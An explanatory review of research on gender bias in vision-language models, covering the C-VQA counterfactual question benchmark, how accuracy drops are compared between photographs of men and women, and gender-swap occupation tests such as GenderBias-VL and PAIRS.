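# Gender bias in vision-language models' answers to counterfactual questions about people in images

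## Counterfactual questions and how accuracy is compared between men and women

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Researchers often test VLMs with visual question answering (VQA), in which the model answers a question about a picture and its reply is scored against a known answer. A counterfactual question adds a supposition but keeps the picture the same. For example, "How many people are there?" becomes "How many people would there be if 3 more people came?" VLMs usually get fewer counterfactual questions right than plain ones. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called C-VQA by adding suppositions to existing questions. In *What If the TV Was Off?*, they reported that accuracy fell more on pictures of women than on pictures of men for most end-to-end models, in which a single trained network produces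 the answer.

### Where the questions and pictures come from

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, set the format that much later work follows for this task. They asked crowd workers to write questions that would stump an imaginary "smart robot" but that anyone looking at the scene could answer. They collected three questions per image, and ten other workers answered each one. An open-ended answer scores min(n/3, 1), where n is the number of workers who gave it, so it gets full marks if at least three workers gave it.

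The photographs came from COCO (Common Objects in Context). *Microsoft COCO* (2014) describes 328,000 images of everyday scenes with 91 categories of object. The dataset's makers chose cluttered scenes with several objects over tidy views of a single one. A person in a COCO photograph therefore tends to appear with surroundings, which matters when comparing photographs of women with photographs of men.

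A model could do well on the first VQA dataset without using the picture much. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". To make guessing less effective, they showed workers a question, its image and 24 similar images, and asked them to pick a similar image for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. The resulting dataset, VQAv2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs on some 200,000 COCO photographs. The winning model of the 2016 VQA challenge, trained on the old data, scored 60.4% on the old questions and 54.2% on the new ones.

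Workers choosing images for VQAv2 could pick an image only if everything the question assumed was true of it, so "What is the woman doing?" needed a visible woman. A model trained on VQAv2 therefore gets very little practice with questions that depart from the picture, as counterfactual questions do.

### How a model reaches an answer

LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), is a simple case of the end-to-end design. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and a small learned projection converts these into "visual tokens" of the same size as word tokens. A language model takes the visual tokens and the question and writes the answer. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes two stages of training. Developers first train the projection alone on captioned pictures. They then adjust the projection and part of the language model on a large set of instructions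 and responses, many of which GPT-4 wrote.

LLaVA's vision encoder receives only the image, so its output is the same for the original question and the counterfactual version. If the supposition changes the answer, the change happens later, when the language model combines the image with the text.

A model's training data also affects the comparison. InstructBLIP, another end-to-end model that Zhang and colleagues tested, was trained on VQAv2 questions, according to *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), so plain questions about COCO photographs are familiar to it. Some of its drop in accuracy on counterfactual questions may come from unfamiliar phrasing rather than from poor reasoning.

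A neuro-symbolic model splits the work of answering a question among separate components. In *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023), a language model receives the question and a list of available vision tools, but not the picture, and writes a short Python program that calls those tools. One example asks how many muffins each kid in a picture can have for it to be fair. The program finds 8 muffins and 2 kids, divides, and returns 4.

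Since Python does the arithmetic, a supposition about numbers should be easy to handle, because the program only has to count the people and add 3. But the language model may leave the supposition out when it writes the program, or pass a question such as "is the cat asleep?" to a vision tool, which can inspect only the picture as it is. Either way, the system answers the original question. The two designs also overlap, because ViperGPT sends simple visual queries to BLIP-2, an end-to-end model that Zhang and colleagues also tested.

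Program-writing is still in use. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026) lists ViperGPT alongside VisProg, a similar system, and Thyme, a more recent one that lets a model crop an image, rotate it or adjust its contrast. The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) treats code as an intermediary between visual perception and logical deduction.

### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

Researchers use the word for three quite different tests, and results from one do not carry over to another.

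C-VQA, the main subject here, puts the supposition in the question. For example, a photograph shows some cats, one of them on a television screen, and the question is how many cats there would be if the TV was off. The model has to get the facts from the picture and then answer as if one of them were different. The supposition usually changes the right answer, even though the image stays the same.

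A second group of researchers changes the person's apparent gender and tries to keep everything else the same. In *GenderBias-VL*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) generated pictures of people at work, then used an image editor to turn each woman into a man or each man into a woman. They asked the model to choose the person's occupation from two options. The edit doesn't change the correct answer, so a model passes if the edit doesn't affect its response, and it doesn't have to reason about a hypothetical situation.

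The word "counterfactual" also covers pictures that contradict common knowledge. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a third leg to chickens and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, then asked models to count the legs or stripes. Five leading models of the time scored 100% on unaltered pictures but averaged 17.05% on altered ones. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) found that the problem persisted in newer models. In *CounterCount*, they compared ordinary and edited pictures across 16 VLMs, whose average accuracy fell from 91.6% to 49.5%, while people's fell only from 98.9% to 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on edited pictures, the models gave the usual number for the thing shown. Six frontier models averaged 22.6% on the tests that Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) assembled in *SABRE*, but that score is biased downward because the tests include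 only items that one strong model had already got wrong.

These counting tests measure whether a model relies on the picture or on its expectations. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, separate the "prior answer", which a learned regularity favours, from the "grounded answer", which the image supports. Putting 16 worked examples before the question raised the largest tested model's accuracy by 27.2 points on pictures where the two answers conflict and by 2.9 points where they agree. The model could evidently make out the legs and colours without the examples, but something else was overriding that information.

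None of that is hypothetical reasoning, and in one respect it is the opposite. Alzahrani and colleagues raised scores by 4.3 points by warning models that some images were altered and telling them to count only what was visible. That instruction helps with a picture of a three-legged chicken, but it would produce the wrong number for "if 3 more people came", because the extra people are not in the image. A model could therefore be good at reporting what an image shows and still fail at hypothetical questions, or the reverse.

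Two older datasets, VQA-CP and CF-VQA, add to the confusion because their names resemble C-VQA. Zhang and colleagues point out that in both datasets the test answers differ by design from the training answers (yellow bananas in training, green ones in the test), and that neither contains "what if" questions.

### Perceived gender

Nobody asked the people in COCO photographs how they identify, so researchers use perceived gender, which an annotator assigns from appearance, usually choosing only between man and woman. A photograph does not reveal gender identity or sex assigned at birth, as *REVISE* (2020), which describes a tool for auditing image datasets, notes about its own labels.

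The gender labels used in the C-VQA comparison come from *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky, 2021). Three crowd workers labelled each of 28,315 people who were large enough in the frame to judge, and each person received the majority label if there was one. Of these people, 47.4% were labelled male, 23.7% female and 26.6% unsure, while 2.2% had no consensus. Any comparison of men and women therefore excludes more than a quarter of them.

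Contradictory labels were most common for children, people with obscured faces and people whose looks go against gender stereotypes, such as women with short hair. Because people with contradictory labels are dropped, the remaining "women" are disproportionately women who look the way annotators expect. If a model did especially badly on other women, a comparison based on these labels could easily fail to show it. Two workers of the same gender disagreed about as often as two of different genders.

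When a photograph showed several people, Zhao and colleagues labelled it with the gender of the largest person. If the second largest person was of the opposite gender and more than half that size, they labelled the image "both" instead. An image in the female group can therefore still include a smaller man.

Other studies label gender differently, so "images of women" can mean rather different sets of images from one study to the next. Earlier work on COCO marked an image as male if a caption mentioned a man and none mentioned a woman. Zhao and colleagues checked these caption-based labels for 5,413 images. They agreed with 66.3% of the labels, disagreed with 1.4%, and judged that the remaining 32.3% of images did not support a single reliable label. *Gender and Racial Bias in Visual Question Answering Datasets* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2022) used the wording of the question instead,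 so a question containing "she" or "girl" counts as a question about women.

### Accuracy, accuracy drop and drop gap

Group accuracy is the share of questions about one group's images that a model answers correctly. Each group has two such figures, one for original questions and one for their counterfactual versions. Two further quantities follow:

- accuracy drop = accuracy on original questions − accuracy on counterfactual questions, within one group
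- drop gap = accuracy drop on images of women − accuracy drop on images of men

A positive drop gap means that the model loses more on women. Take an invented model with these scores:

| | Original | Counterfactual | Accuracy drop | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images of men | 60% | 36% | 24 points | 60% |
| Images of women | 50% | 30% | 20 points | 60% |

The drop gap is 20 − 24 = −4 points, so by that measure the model treats men worse. Yet it is less accurate on women for both kinds of question, by 10 points on the originals and 6 on the counterfactuals. Accuracy falls by the same proportion for both groups.

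The clash arises because the drop gap equals women's shortfall on counterfactual questions minus their shortfall on original questions, here 6 − 10 = −4. It shows whether the shortfall grows or shrinks when the supposition is added, but not how large the shortfall was originally or which group was ahead. If a model keeps the same fraction of its accuracy for both groups, the group with the higher original score will have the bigger drop in points. A positive drop gap can therefore appear simply because the model was more accurate on the original questions about women than on those about men.

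The drop gap is still useful because each counterfactual question shares its photograph with an original question, so the subtraction removes some of the difficulty caused by the photograph, such as a blurred or crowded scene. Readers who rely on a model's answers will care more about plain accuracy, while the drop is for those who want to know how much the supposition lowers accuracy. Both need all four accuracies, which can't be calculated from the drop gap alone.

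### Group and individual fairness

The drop gap compares averages, so it is a measure of group fairness, which here means that a model performs equally well, on average, on images of men and images of women.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines individual fairness as the principle that similar individuals should receive similar treatment. Formally, a distance d(x, y) measures how much two individuals differ in ways relevant to the task, and the system's probabilities over outcomes for x and y must differ by no more than that distance. Suppose two pictures differ only in the apparent gender of one person, and the question is how many people are present. Gender is irrelevant to the count, so the distance is zero and the model should give each possible answer the same probability for both pictures.

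In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed a related causal definition, under which a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Xiao and colleagues build on this definition by measuring how much a model's probability for the correct occupation changes after the gender edit. Editing a picture only approximates the definition, because it changes how the person looks but not the life that led them to be in the scene.

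A model can be equally accurate for men and women on average and still treat individuals unfairly because of their gender. Dwork and colleagues give cases in which group statistics match but the outcome for an individual is blatantly unfair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) shows that a predictor can easily satisfy a group-level parity rule and violate counterfactual fairness. For example, a VQA model could be wrong only for the woman in half of its gender-swapped pairs and only for the man in the other half. Its average accuracy would be the same for men and women, even though swapping the gender changed its answer in every pair.

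A model can also show a drop gap without treating men and women differently. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) notes that if male and female students differ in how likely they are to drop out, treating similar students alike will produce unequal results for the two groups. The same can happen with photographs. For example, if women in COCO appeared more often in crowded scenes, and crowded scenes made suppositions harder, a model that ignored gender completely would still show a positive drop gap.

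## The finding that models lose more accuracy on pictures of women

The claim that VLMs are biased against women when they answer counterfactual questions comes from one analysis by Zhang and colleagues, who mainly wanted to find out how well models handle counterfactual questions of any kind. They also compared the results for men and women, using the photographs that another team had already labeled by perceived gender, and concluded that the models show "systematic bias in answering gender-related counterfactual questions".

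### Writing the questions

The comparison of men and women uses C-VQA-Real, the part of the benchmark that contains photographs. It has 3,144 items, each with a photograph, a question from VQAv2 and a counterfactual version of that question. The other part, C-VQA-Synthetic, has 3,000 computer-generated puzzles about flowers and dots, so the comparison leaves it out.

C-VQA-Real has three types of question:

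| Type | Number | Original question | Counterfactual question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct counting | 1,150 | How many laptops does he have? (answer: 2) | How many laptops would there be with one more added? (answer: 3) |
| Indirect counting | 864 | How many cats are in the image? (answer: 2) | How many cats would there be if the TV was off? (answer: 1) |
| Yes/no | 1,130 | Are the goggles covering her eyes? (answer: yes) | Would the goggles be covering her eyes if she took them off? (answer: no) |

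In a direct counting question, the supposition specifies how the number changes. In an indirect one, the model has to work out which things the supposition affects, such as the cat on the television screen. In a yes/no question, the supposition usually reverses the answer. The laptop example comes from the released question files, *C VQA*, and the goggles example comes from the instructions that Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT.

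The team wrote 200 questions of each type by hand, then gave ChatGPT hand-written examples to follow. For a direct counting question, ChatGPT read the original question and answer, added or removed some items, worked out the new total and wrote the new question. Starting with the supposition failed for yes/no questions, because it often left the answer unchanged or impossible to determine. So the team had ChatGPT reverse the answer first and then write a supposition that would make the reversed answer true.

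Indirect questions caused more problems. ChatGPT had only the text, which didn't give the positions or colours of things in the photograph, and it tended to treat everything as gone. The team therefore wrote all the indirect questions by hand.

At least two people then checked each image, removing questions that no longer depended on the picture or had no definite answer, and correcting wrong answers. Some errors remained. One item in *C VQA* asks how many dogs would be black and how many brown if one brown dog disappeared and two black dogs joined, but lists only one answer, 3. The instructions to ChatGPT also contain a mistake. In an example that starts with two zebras, one is removed and two are added, and the total is worked out as 3, but the new answer is given as 1. Errors like these add noise to every model's score, but they would produce a gender gap only if they were more common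 for one group's photographs.

Some of the yes/no questions can be answered without the picture. Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT examples that include "Would these vegetables be cooked if they were raw?" and "Would he be happy if he was laughing?" When a model gets such a question wrong, it has probably described the picture and ignored the supposition, rather than misidentified what the picture shows.

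### How much accuracy the models lost

Zhang and colleagues tested twelve end-to-end models and two neuro-symbolic systems, all current in 2023. The table covers seven of the fourteen and lists the percentage of original questions each answered correctly, then the percentage of counterfactual questions. The name in brackets after InstructBLIP is its language model.

| Model | Direct counting | Indirect counting | Yes/no |
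|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 65.1 → 30.7 | 69.2 → 29.4 | 88.1 → 49.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 62.0 → 41.0 | 66.4 → 41.2 | 88.0 → 60.7 |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna-7B) | 64.5 → 30.1 | 64.2 → 30.2 | 83.9 → 50.4 |
| InstructBLIP (Flan-T5-XXL) | 57.7 → 42.1 | 58.9 → 43.8 | 83.1 → 73.9 |
| LLaVA-13B | 31.2 → 31.2 | 38.3 → 31.4 | 67.3 → 64.3 |
| ViperGPT (neuro-symbolic) | 83.8 → 71.4 | 78.6 → 30.2 | 95.0 → 28.2 |
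| VisProg (neuro-symbolic) | 40.3 → 39.9 | 38.4 → 16.8 | 75.4 → 29.5 |

Qwen-VL-Chat loses more than half its accuracy on both kinds of counting question. Its average drop across the three question types, weighted by number of questions, is about 37 points, compared with 24 for LLaVA-1.5-13B and 34 for InstructBLIP with Vicuna-7B. InstructBLIP with Flan-T5-XXL loses only about 13 points, so the choice of language model makes a large difference.

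On the yes/no questions, the more common answer is right 55% of the time, so a model that always gave it would beat Qwen-VL-Chat's 49.3%. ViperGPT's 28.2% is far worse than guessing. The suppositions usually reverse the answer, so ViperGPT most likely scores this low because it often answers the original question. Zhang and colleagues read some of the programs ChatGPT wrote for ViperGPT and found that ChatGPT sometimes misunderstood the supposition or left it out. They also tried six other code-writing models in place of ChatGPT, and the drop on indirect questions stayed between 47 and 54 points.

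ViperGPT does much better at direct counting. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this contrast that neuro-symbolic models do worse than end-to-end ones at complex reasoning. VisProg fits this conclusion less well, because its score drops by 21.6 points on indirect questions, compared with 39.8 for Qwen-VL-Chat. Its final score of 16.8% is still the lowest of the fourteen models.

They also suggest that direct counting questions cause smaller drops because they take only one step of reasoning. The drops are smaller for six of the twelve end-to-end models. For others, such as CogVLM-Chat, direct counting causes the largest drop of the three question types, so the number of reasoning steps can't be the whole explanation.

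LLaVA-13B is unusual in scoring 31.2% on direct counting both before and after the supposition. Zhang and colleagues examined its answers and found that it often got the counterfactual question right and the original wrong. Its score therefore stayed the same because gains and losses cancelled out, not because its reasoning was sound.

A model can sometimes get the apparently harder question right without doing any arithmetic. One item in *C VQA* shows a photograph with no people and asks how many there would be if 3 people appeared. A model can answer correctly by repeating the 3. Seven of 100 direct counting questions from the released files start from zero in this way. On the rest, repeating the number in the question usually gives a wrong answer.

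Asking the models to reason before answering did not help much. Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions for four end-to-end models. LLaVA-1.5-13B gained at most one point on any type of counterfactual question. The other three got worse on every type. InstructBLIP with Vicuna-13B, for example, fell from 41.7% to 34.2% on direct counting and from 61.8% to 51.0% on yes/no questions.

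Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-4V, the strongest model available to them, on a random 10% of C-VQA-Real, or roughly 314 questions. Its accuracy fell from 50.4% to 14.6% on direct counting, from 56.8% to 40.7% on indirect counting and from 65.9% to 48.0% on yes/no questions. They warn against comparing these figures with the full results. Surprisingly, GPT-4V did worst on direct counting, which involves the simplest sums, and the scoring may partly explain this. The code they released reduces each reply to one number or a yes or no before scoring it. A reply such as "there are 2 people, and 3 more would make 5" contains three numbers, so its score depends on which one the code keeps. The released scripts don't cover GPT-4V, so this explanation is only a possibility.

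### Comparing photographs of men and women

C-VQA-Real has no gender labels, so Zhang and colleagues looked for its photographs in the set labelled by Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky, and found 985. They kept the 717 that they describe as containing only men or only women, 510 of men and 207 of women. The labels also cover skin colour, but Zhang and colleagues reported no comparison by it.

For each model they then calculated two differences:

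- diff(male) = male(ori) − male(cf)
- diff(female) = female(ori) − female(cf)

"Ori" is the model's accuracy on a group's original questions, and "cf" is its accuracy on the counterfactual versions. The accuracy drop from "ori" to "cf" is diff(male) for men and diff(female) for women, and the drop gap is diff(female) − diff(male).

Each photograph comes with one original and one counterfactual question, so the drop in accuracy can also be calculated photograph by photograph. A photograph counts as a loss if the model gets the original right and the counterfactual wrong, and as a gain if it does the reverse. It counts as neither if both answers are right or both are wrong. Suppose a model had 60 losses and 10 gains on the 207 photographs of women. Its drop would be 50/207, or about 24 percentage points. To have the same drop on the 510 photographs of men, it would need a net loss of about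 123.

For most end-to-end models, diff(female) was larger than diff(male), while the neuro-symbolic models lost more accuracy on pictures of men. Zhang and colleagues show the differences in a bar chart but give no values in the text or tables, so they don't report the size of the gap. The size matters for judging whether the gap could be chance, because each answer about a photograph of women changes that group's accuracy by nearly half a percentage point. They also don't say how many models "most" refers to, though it would be at least seven if the chart covers all twelve end-to-end models in their main results. They don't separate the gender results by type of question.

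In the earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues concluded that most end-to-end models do worse on counterfactual questions in the female group than in the male group. That doesn't follow from the two differences, because the group with the larger drop can still have the higher score. In the version published at CVPR, a computer vision conference, they wrote that the models "struggle more" with images of women when the question contains a supposition. This is closer to what they measured, if "struggle more" means losing more accuracy rather than scoring lower.

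### The InstructBLIP example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the gap with two photographs, one of men and one of women, and InstructBLIP (Vicuna-7B)'s answers to a question about each. One question is how many people are in the water, and the other is how many people can be seen. The model correctly answers 2 to both. The counterfactual version of each question adds 3 people, so the right answer becomes 5.

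The model answers 5 for the photograph of men, which adds nothing to diff(male), and 3 for the photograph of women, which adds one loss to diff(female).

The wrong answer, 3, is the number given in the supposition, so the model may have repeated it without adding the two women already there. The model counted the women correctly when asked the plain question, so it probably didn't fail to see them. It could also have reached 3 another way, such as by adding one person instead of three, and a single answer isn't enough to tell which happened.

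The example also cannot show that gender caused the mistake, because the photographs differ in more than the gender of the people and the questions are worded differently. The model answers only 30.1% of direct counterfactual questions correctly, so there are almost certainly other pairs in which it gets the women's photograph right and the men's wrong. The evidence for the pattern comes from the 717 photographs, and the example only illustrates it.

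### What "gender-related" means here

Zhang and colleagues grouped the questions they call "gender-related" by the gender of the person in the photograph, so the questions themselves need not be about men or women. If a photograph shows a woman at a desk, a question about the number of screens on the desk belongs to the female group.

Many of the questions in the gender comparison are likely to have nothing to do with anyone's gender. Of the same 100 direct counting questions from *C VQA*, 16 ask for a number of people and only six mention gender, through words such as "men", "girls" or "his". The rest are about things like zebras, plates and trains. Questions about people are probably more common in the gender comparison, because its 717 photographs all show people, while the 100 questions come from the whole benchmark.

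Adding the supposition can also remove gendered words from the question, even though the photograph stays the same. The question about how many laptops "he" has becomes one about how many laptops "there" would be, and a question about the wheels on "his skateboard" becomes one about wheels in general. A model whose answers were affected by the word "he" would be affected only on the original question.

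### The case for a systematic bias

The loose label weakens the finding less than it might seem to, because most of these questions can be answered without considering the person's gender. The number of laptops on a desk, for example, doesn't depend on whose desk it is, even after one more is added. If the questions had been about gender, the right answers might have differed between men and women for good reason. Here, a larger loss of accuracy on pictures of women would be hard to defend as a sensible use of information.

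The subtraction also makes it less likely that the larger drop for women arises just because models recognise things less reliably in photographs of them. A model with that problem would also do worse on the original questions, so its drop would not necessarily be larger for women. In the InstructBLIP example, the model counts the two women correctly and makes a mistake only when the question adds a supposition.

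There is little reason to suspect that Zhang and colleagues chose photographs to get the result they wanted. Another team had already made the gender labels for a study of image captions, and the comparison could include only photographs that appeared in both datasets. The gap also appears in most of the end-to-end models, which come from several developers and use different language models, so a quirk in one model's training is a less likely explanation. But the models were all tested on the same 717 photographs, and anything unusual about those photographs would affect all of the results. The agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each had been tested on different photographs.

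The result for neuro-symbolic models is harder to interpret, but it may be the most useful clue, because it shows that the direction of the gap depends on how the system works. We would expect every kind of system to lose more accuracy on photographs of women if those photographs simply came with harder suppositions. ViperGPT's language model never receives the photograph, so a person's appearance can affect only the vision tools that its program calls, not how it handles the supposition. An end-to-end model processes the image and the supposition together, so the person's appearance could interfere with its reasoning.

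That would explain why only end-to-end models lose more on women, but not why neuro-symbolic ones lose more on men. The main results also include only two neuro-symbolic systems, and each fails in its own way. ViperGPT, for example, fails when its program leaves out the supposition. Its loss varies widely across the three question types, from 12.4 points on direct counting to 66.8 on yes/no questions, so its gender result could depend heavily on the mix of types that happened to fall in each group.

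Zhang and colleagues did not propose a cause, but called for further studies to understand the reasons and make the models' reasoning fairer. Their comparison used different photographs for men and women, so they could not check whether changing only the person's gender in a scene would change a model's answer.

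## The view that learned stereotypes change the answer when only gender changes

Xiao and colleagues tested whether a model's answer changes when only the person's gender does, which the C-VQA comparison could not test. They found that models usually shifted their choice of occupation towards the stereotype. For example, models were more likely to choose "pilot" over "flight attendant" if the person looked like a man. The researchers think the models learned these stereotypes from their training data.

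The method comes close to measuring what people usually mean by discrimination. If a model mistakes a female chief executive for a secretary, we want to know whether it would have made the same mistake about a man at the same desk. Averages over all the men and women in a dataset can't show that.

The GenderBias-VL benchmark first appeared in a 2024 preprint that tested 15 open models (models that anyone can download). Xiao and colleagues published a journal version in December 2025 that covers 19, with the same 34,581 question pairs and 177 occupations.

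### Making the pictures

The team started with 248 occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. For each combination of gender and occupation, such as "a female chief executive", ChatGPT wrote five prompts, and the image generator Stable Diffusion XL made 20 pictures from each prompt. The image editor InstructPix2Pix then made a second version of every picture, following the instruction "turn her into a male" or "turn him into a female".

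Automatic filters removed unsuitable content and any picture that did not show exactly one person. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, then classified the gender of the person in each picture. The team kept a pair only if this classification matched the intended gender in both pictures. They kept up to 20 pairs for each combination of gender and occupation, 5,924 in total.

The team edited pictures in both directions, turning men into women and women into men. Suppose that editing makes pictures slightly worse, so that models recognise the occupation less often. If the team had only turned men into women, every woman would be in an edited picture and every man in an original, and the loss of quality would look like bias. With edits in both directions, this error should roughly cancel out, unless the editor also changed something besides gender, such as the clothes, in a stereotyped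 way.

### Choosing the two options

Each question offers two occupations, the one used to generate the picture and a similar one dominated by the other gender. To find pairs, Xiao and colleagues used the labour statistics to sort occupations into male-dominated and female-dominated groups. They used CLIP to measure how similar two occupations were in their pictures and in their names, rescaled both measures to between 0 and 1, and averaged them.

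They kept pairs that scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring of five well-known stereotyped pairs, and allowed each occupation at most ten partners. This left 486 pairs, made up of 85 male-dominated and 92 female-dominated occupations. Because the same picture can appear with several wrong options, 5,924 pairs of pictures produce 34,581 pairs of questions.

The team changed gender in three ways:

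| What changes | Picture | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Image and text | A man in one version, a woman in the other | Names the person's gender, to match the picture |
| Image only | A man in one version, a woman in the other | "What is the person's occupation in this image?" both times |
| Text only | The same picture both times, with the person greyed out | Names a different gender each time |

The image-only condition is the closest to C-VQA, where the gender groups depend on the photograph and the question often doesn't mention gender.

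### Measuring the bias

For the open models, Xiao and colleagues recorded the probability that the model gave to each option. The measure of bias for one occupation is how much more probability the correct answer gets when the person is a man:

- bias(occupation) = average of [P(correct occupation, man) − P(correct occupation, woman)]

They combine the two occupations in a pair like this:

- pair bias = ½ × [bias(male-dominated occupation) − bias(female-dominated occupation)]

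A pair bias is positive when the model follows the stereotype and negative when the model goes against it. A model's overall bias is the average absolute value of its pair biases.

Suppose an invented model is tested on the pair "pilot" and "flight attendant". For a picture of a pilot, the model gives "pilot" a probability of 0.90 if the pilot is a man and 0.70 if the pilot is a woman, so bias(pilot) is 0.20. For a picture of a flight attendant, it gives "flight attendant" a probability of 0.65 for a man and 0.75 for a woman, so bias(flight attendant) is −0.10. The pair bias is ½ × [0.20 − (−0.10)] = 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

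Xiao and colleagues also calculate a combined score that rewards a model for being both accurate and unbiased:

- combined score = accuracy × (1 − size of the pair bias)

The invented model ranks the correct option first in all four cases, so its accuracy is 100% and its combined score is 1.00 × 0.85 = 0.85, or 85 out of 100.

A user of this model would never see a wrong answer, even though its pair bias is 15 points. The measure can therefore detect a change in the model's confidence that doesn't affect its answer. To check for changes in the answers, Xiao and colleagues used a second measure based only on the option the model picks. In the image-only condition, the gender edits did change some of InstructBLIP's answers. Its overall bias was 3.23 points when measured by probability and 5.66 when measured by choices.

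### How large the shifts were

Across the preprint's 15 open models and three conditions, the average overall bias was 3.09 percentage points. The average was 9.25 points on each model's 50 most biased pairs, about a tenth of the total. Gender therefore made little difference for most pairs of occupations but a considerable difference for a few.

The average shift was about 3.4 points when gender changed in both image and text, 3.2 when it changed only in the image, and 2.7 when it changed only in the text. The text-only result is especially useful to Xiao and colleagues because only the gender named in the question changes. The picture stays the same, so a careless edit can't explain the shift. This result shows that these models associate gender with occupation, though it doesn't rule out bad edits in the other two conditions.

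The direction of the shifts also supports the stereotype explanation. Random noise would push the models towards the stereotype about as often as away from it, but most pair biases were positive, and they broadly followed the gender balance of real occupations. Some of the exceptions also fit a stereotype. Financial managers are classed as female-dominated in the labour statistics, but in eight of the job's ten pairs, InstructBLIP treated it as the more masculine occupation. In a study of 22 open models, *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, Girrbach, Huang and colleagues also found that models reproduce real-world occupational imbalances.

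Xiao and colleagues list ten of the worst pairs, using each occupation only once:

| Male-dominated option | Female-dominated option | Pair bias (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist | Dental hygienist | 37.3 | 70.6% |
| Chief executive | Executive secretary | 34.0 | 78.1% |
| Surgeon | Surgical technologist | 30.6 | 57.5% |
| Lawyer | Legal secretary | 30.2 | 52.6% |
| Refractory machinery mechanic | Filling machine operator | 26.9 | 74.1% |
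| Aircraft pilot | Flight attendant | 25.4 | 86.7% |
| Computer systems manager | Receptionist | 24.1 | 79.7% |
| Emergency medical technician | Licensed practical nurse | 23.6 | 75.2% |
| Network architect | Billing clerk | 22.9 | 75.5% |
| Financial analyst | Human resources manager | 13.9 | 80.0% |

These seem to be results for individual models, not averages. For example, the figure for dentists matches the highest pair bias recorded for one model, InternLM-XComposer2. A typical model would have a smaller bias on the same pair.

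The accuracy column suggests why some pairs show so much bias. At 52.6% accuracy, the model can barely tell lawyers from legal secretaries, probably because a picture of someone in a suit in an office with some papers could show either. A stereotype can affect the answer more when the picture is ambiguous. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the model tested on pilots and flight attendants was right 86.7% of the time and still had a bias of 25.4 points.

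Xiao and colleagues also tested two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini-Pro, on these ten pairs, using the measure based on choices. Both showed bias, and Gemini-Pro's was nearly three times as large as GPT-4o's. GPT-4o got a better combined score than InstructBLIP, the best of the open models. That comparison may favor GPT-4o, since the team picked the ten pairs because open models did badly on them. The results also don't show how either commercial model would do on the other 476 pairs.

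### Why a model that guesses can look unbiased

If a model picks an option at random, changing the person's gender doesn't affect its choice, so its measured bias is zero. The same is true of a model that always picks the first option. Neither model is fair in any useful sense, because neither uses the picture.

To detect a preference for one position, Xiao and colleagues swapped the order of the options and measured how much accuracy changed. A model that always picked the first option would be right every time in one order and wrong every time in the other, a difference of 100 points. The table shows the results for six of the models when gender changed in both image and text, along with a baseline that guesses at random:

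| Model | Accuracy | Change when options swap | Overall bias | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 49.6% | 70.7 | 0.2 | 49.0 |
| LLaMA-Adapter-v2 | 55.7% | 86.2 | 0.6 | 55.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.2% | 95.7 | 1.9 | 51.6 |
| InstructBLIP | 77.5% | 14.1 | 4.1 | 74.3 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 77.8% | 9.5 | 6.3 | 72.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 77.6% | 8.8 | 6.5 | 72.6 |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |

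LLaVA-1.5-7B was right almost every time with the options in one order and only about 4% of the time in the other. Its low bias is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't learned the stereotypes, since answering by position could keep them from affecting its answers.

This also weakens the preprint's claim that models become more biased as they become more powerful. Some of that pattern is built into the test, because a model has to understand the question before a stereotype can affect its answer. High accuracy doesn't determine how biased a model is, since the last three models in the table have almost the same accuracy but mPLUG-Owl2's bias is more than 1.5 times InstructBLIP's.

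The combined score stops a model that guesses from ranking first, but it depends much more on accuracy than on bias. A model with 80% accuracy and a bias of 10 points on every pair scores 72, which beats an unbiased model with 70% accuracy. Looking at the two figures separately gives a clearer picture of bias.

### Pictures with no right answer

Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, ran a smaller test of the same idea with deliberately ambiguous pictures. Their dataset, PAIRS, has 50 scenes, each in four versions that show a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman. For each scene, they used the image generator Midjourney to create one acceptable picture and then variations of it. They checked by hand that the four versions matched in everything that seemed relevant.

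Twenty of the scenes could show either of two occupations, one more male-dominated than the other. A person in hospital scrubs, for example, could be a doctor or a nurse. Fraser and Kiritchenko asked four models, including InstructBLIP and LLaVA, to choose between the two occupations. They scored each answer +1 for the more male-dominated occupation, −1 for the other, and 0 for a refusal or any other reply. With 20 scenes, two skin colours and three attempts at each question, every model gave 120 answers about men and 120 about women.

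An unbiased model could refuse, guess, or use some other clue in the picture, but its average score should be the same for both genders. All four models scored higher for men, each by a statistically significant margin. They tended to call men in scrubs doctors and women in scrubs nurses. They more often called a person with a headset a systems administrator if male and a receptionist if female. As Fraser and Kiritchenko point out, the results for single scenes are less reliable because each rests on so few answers.

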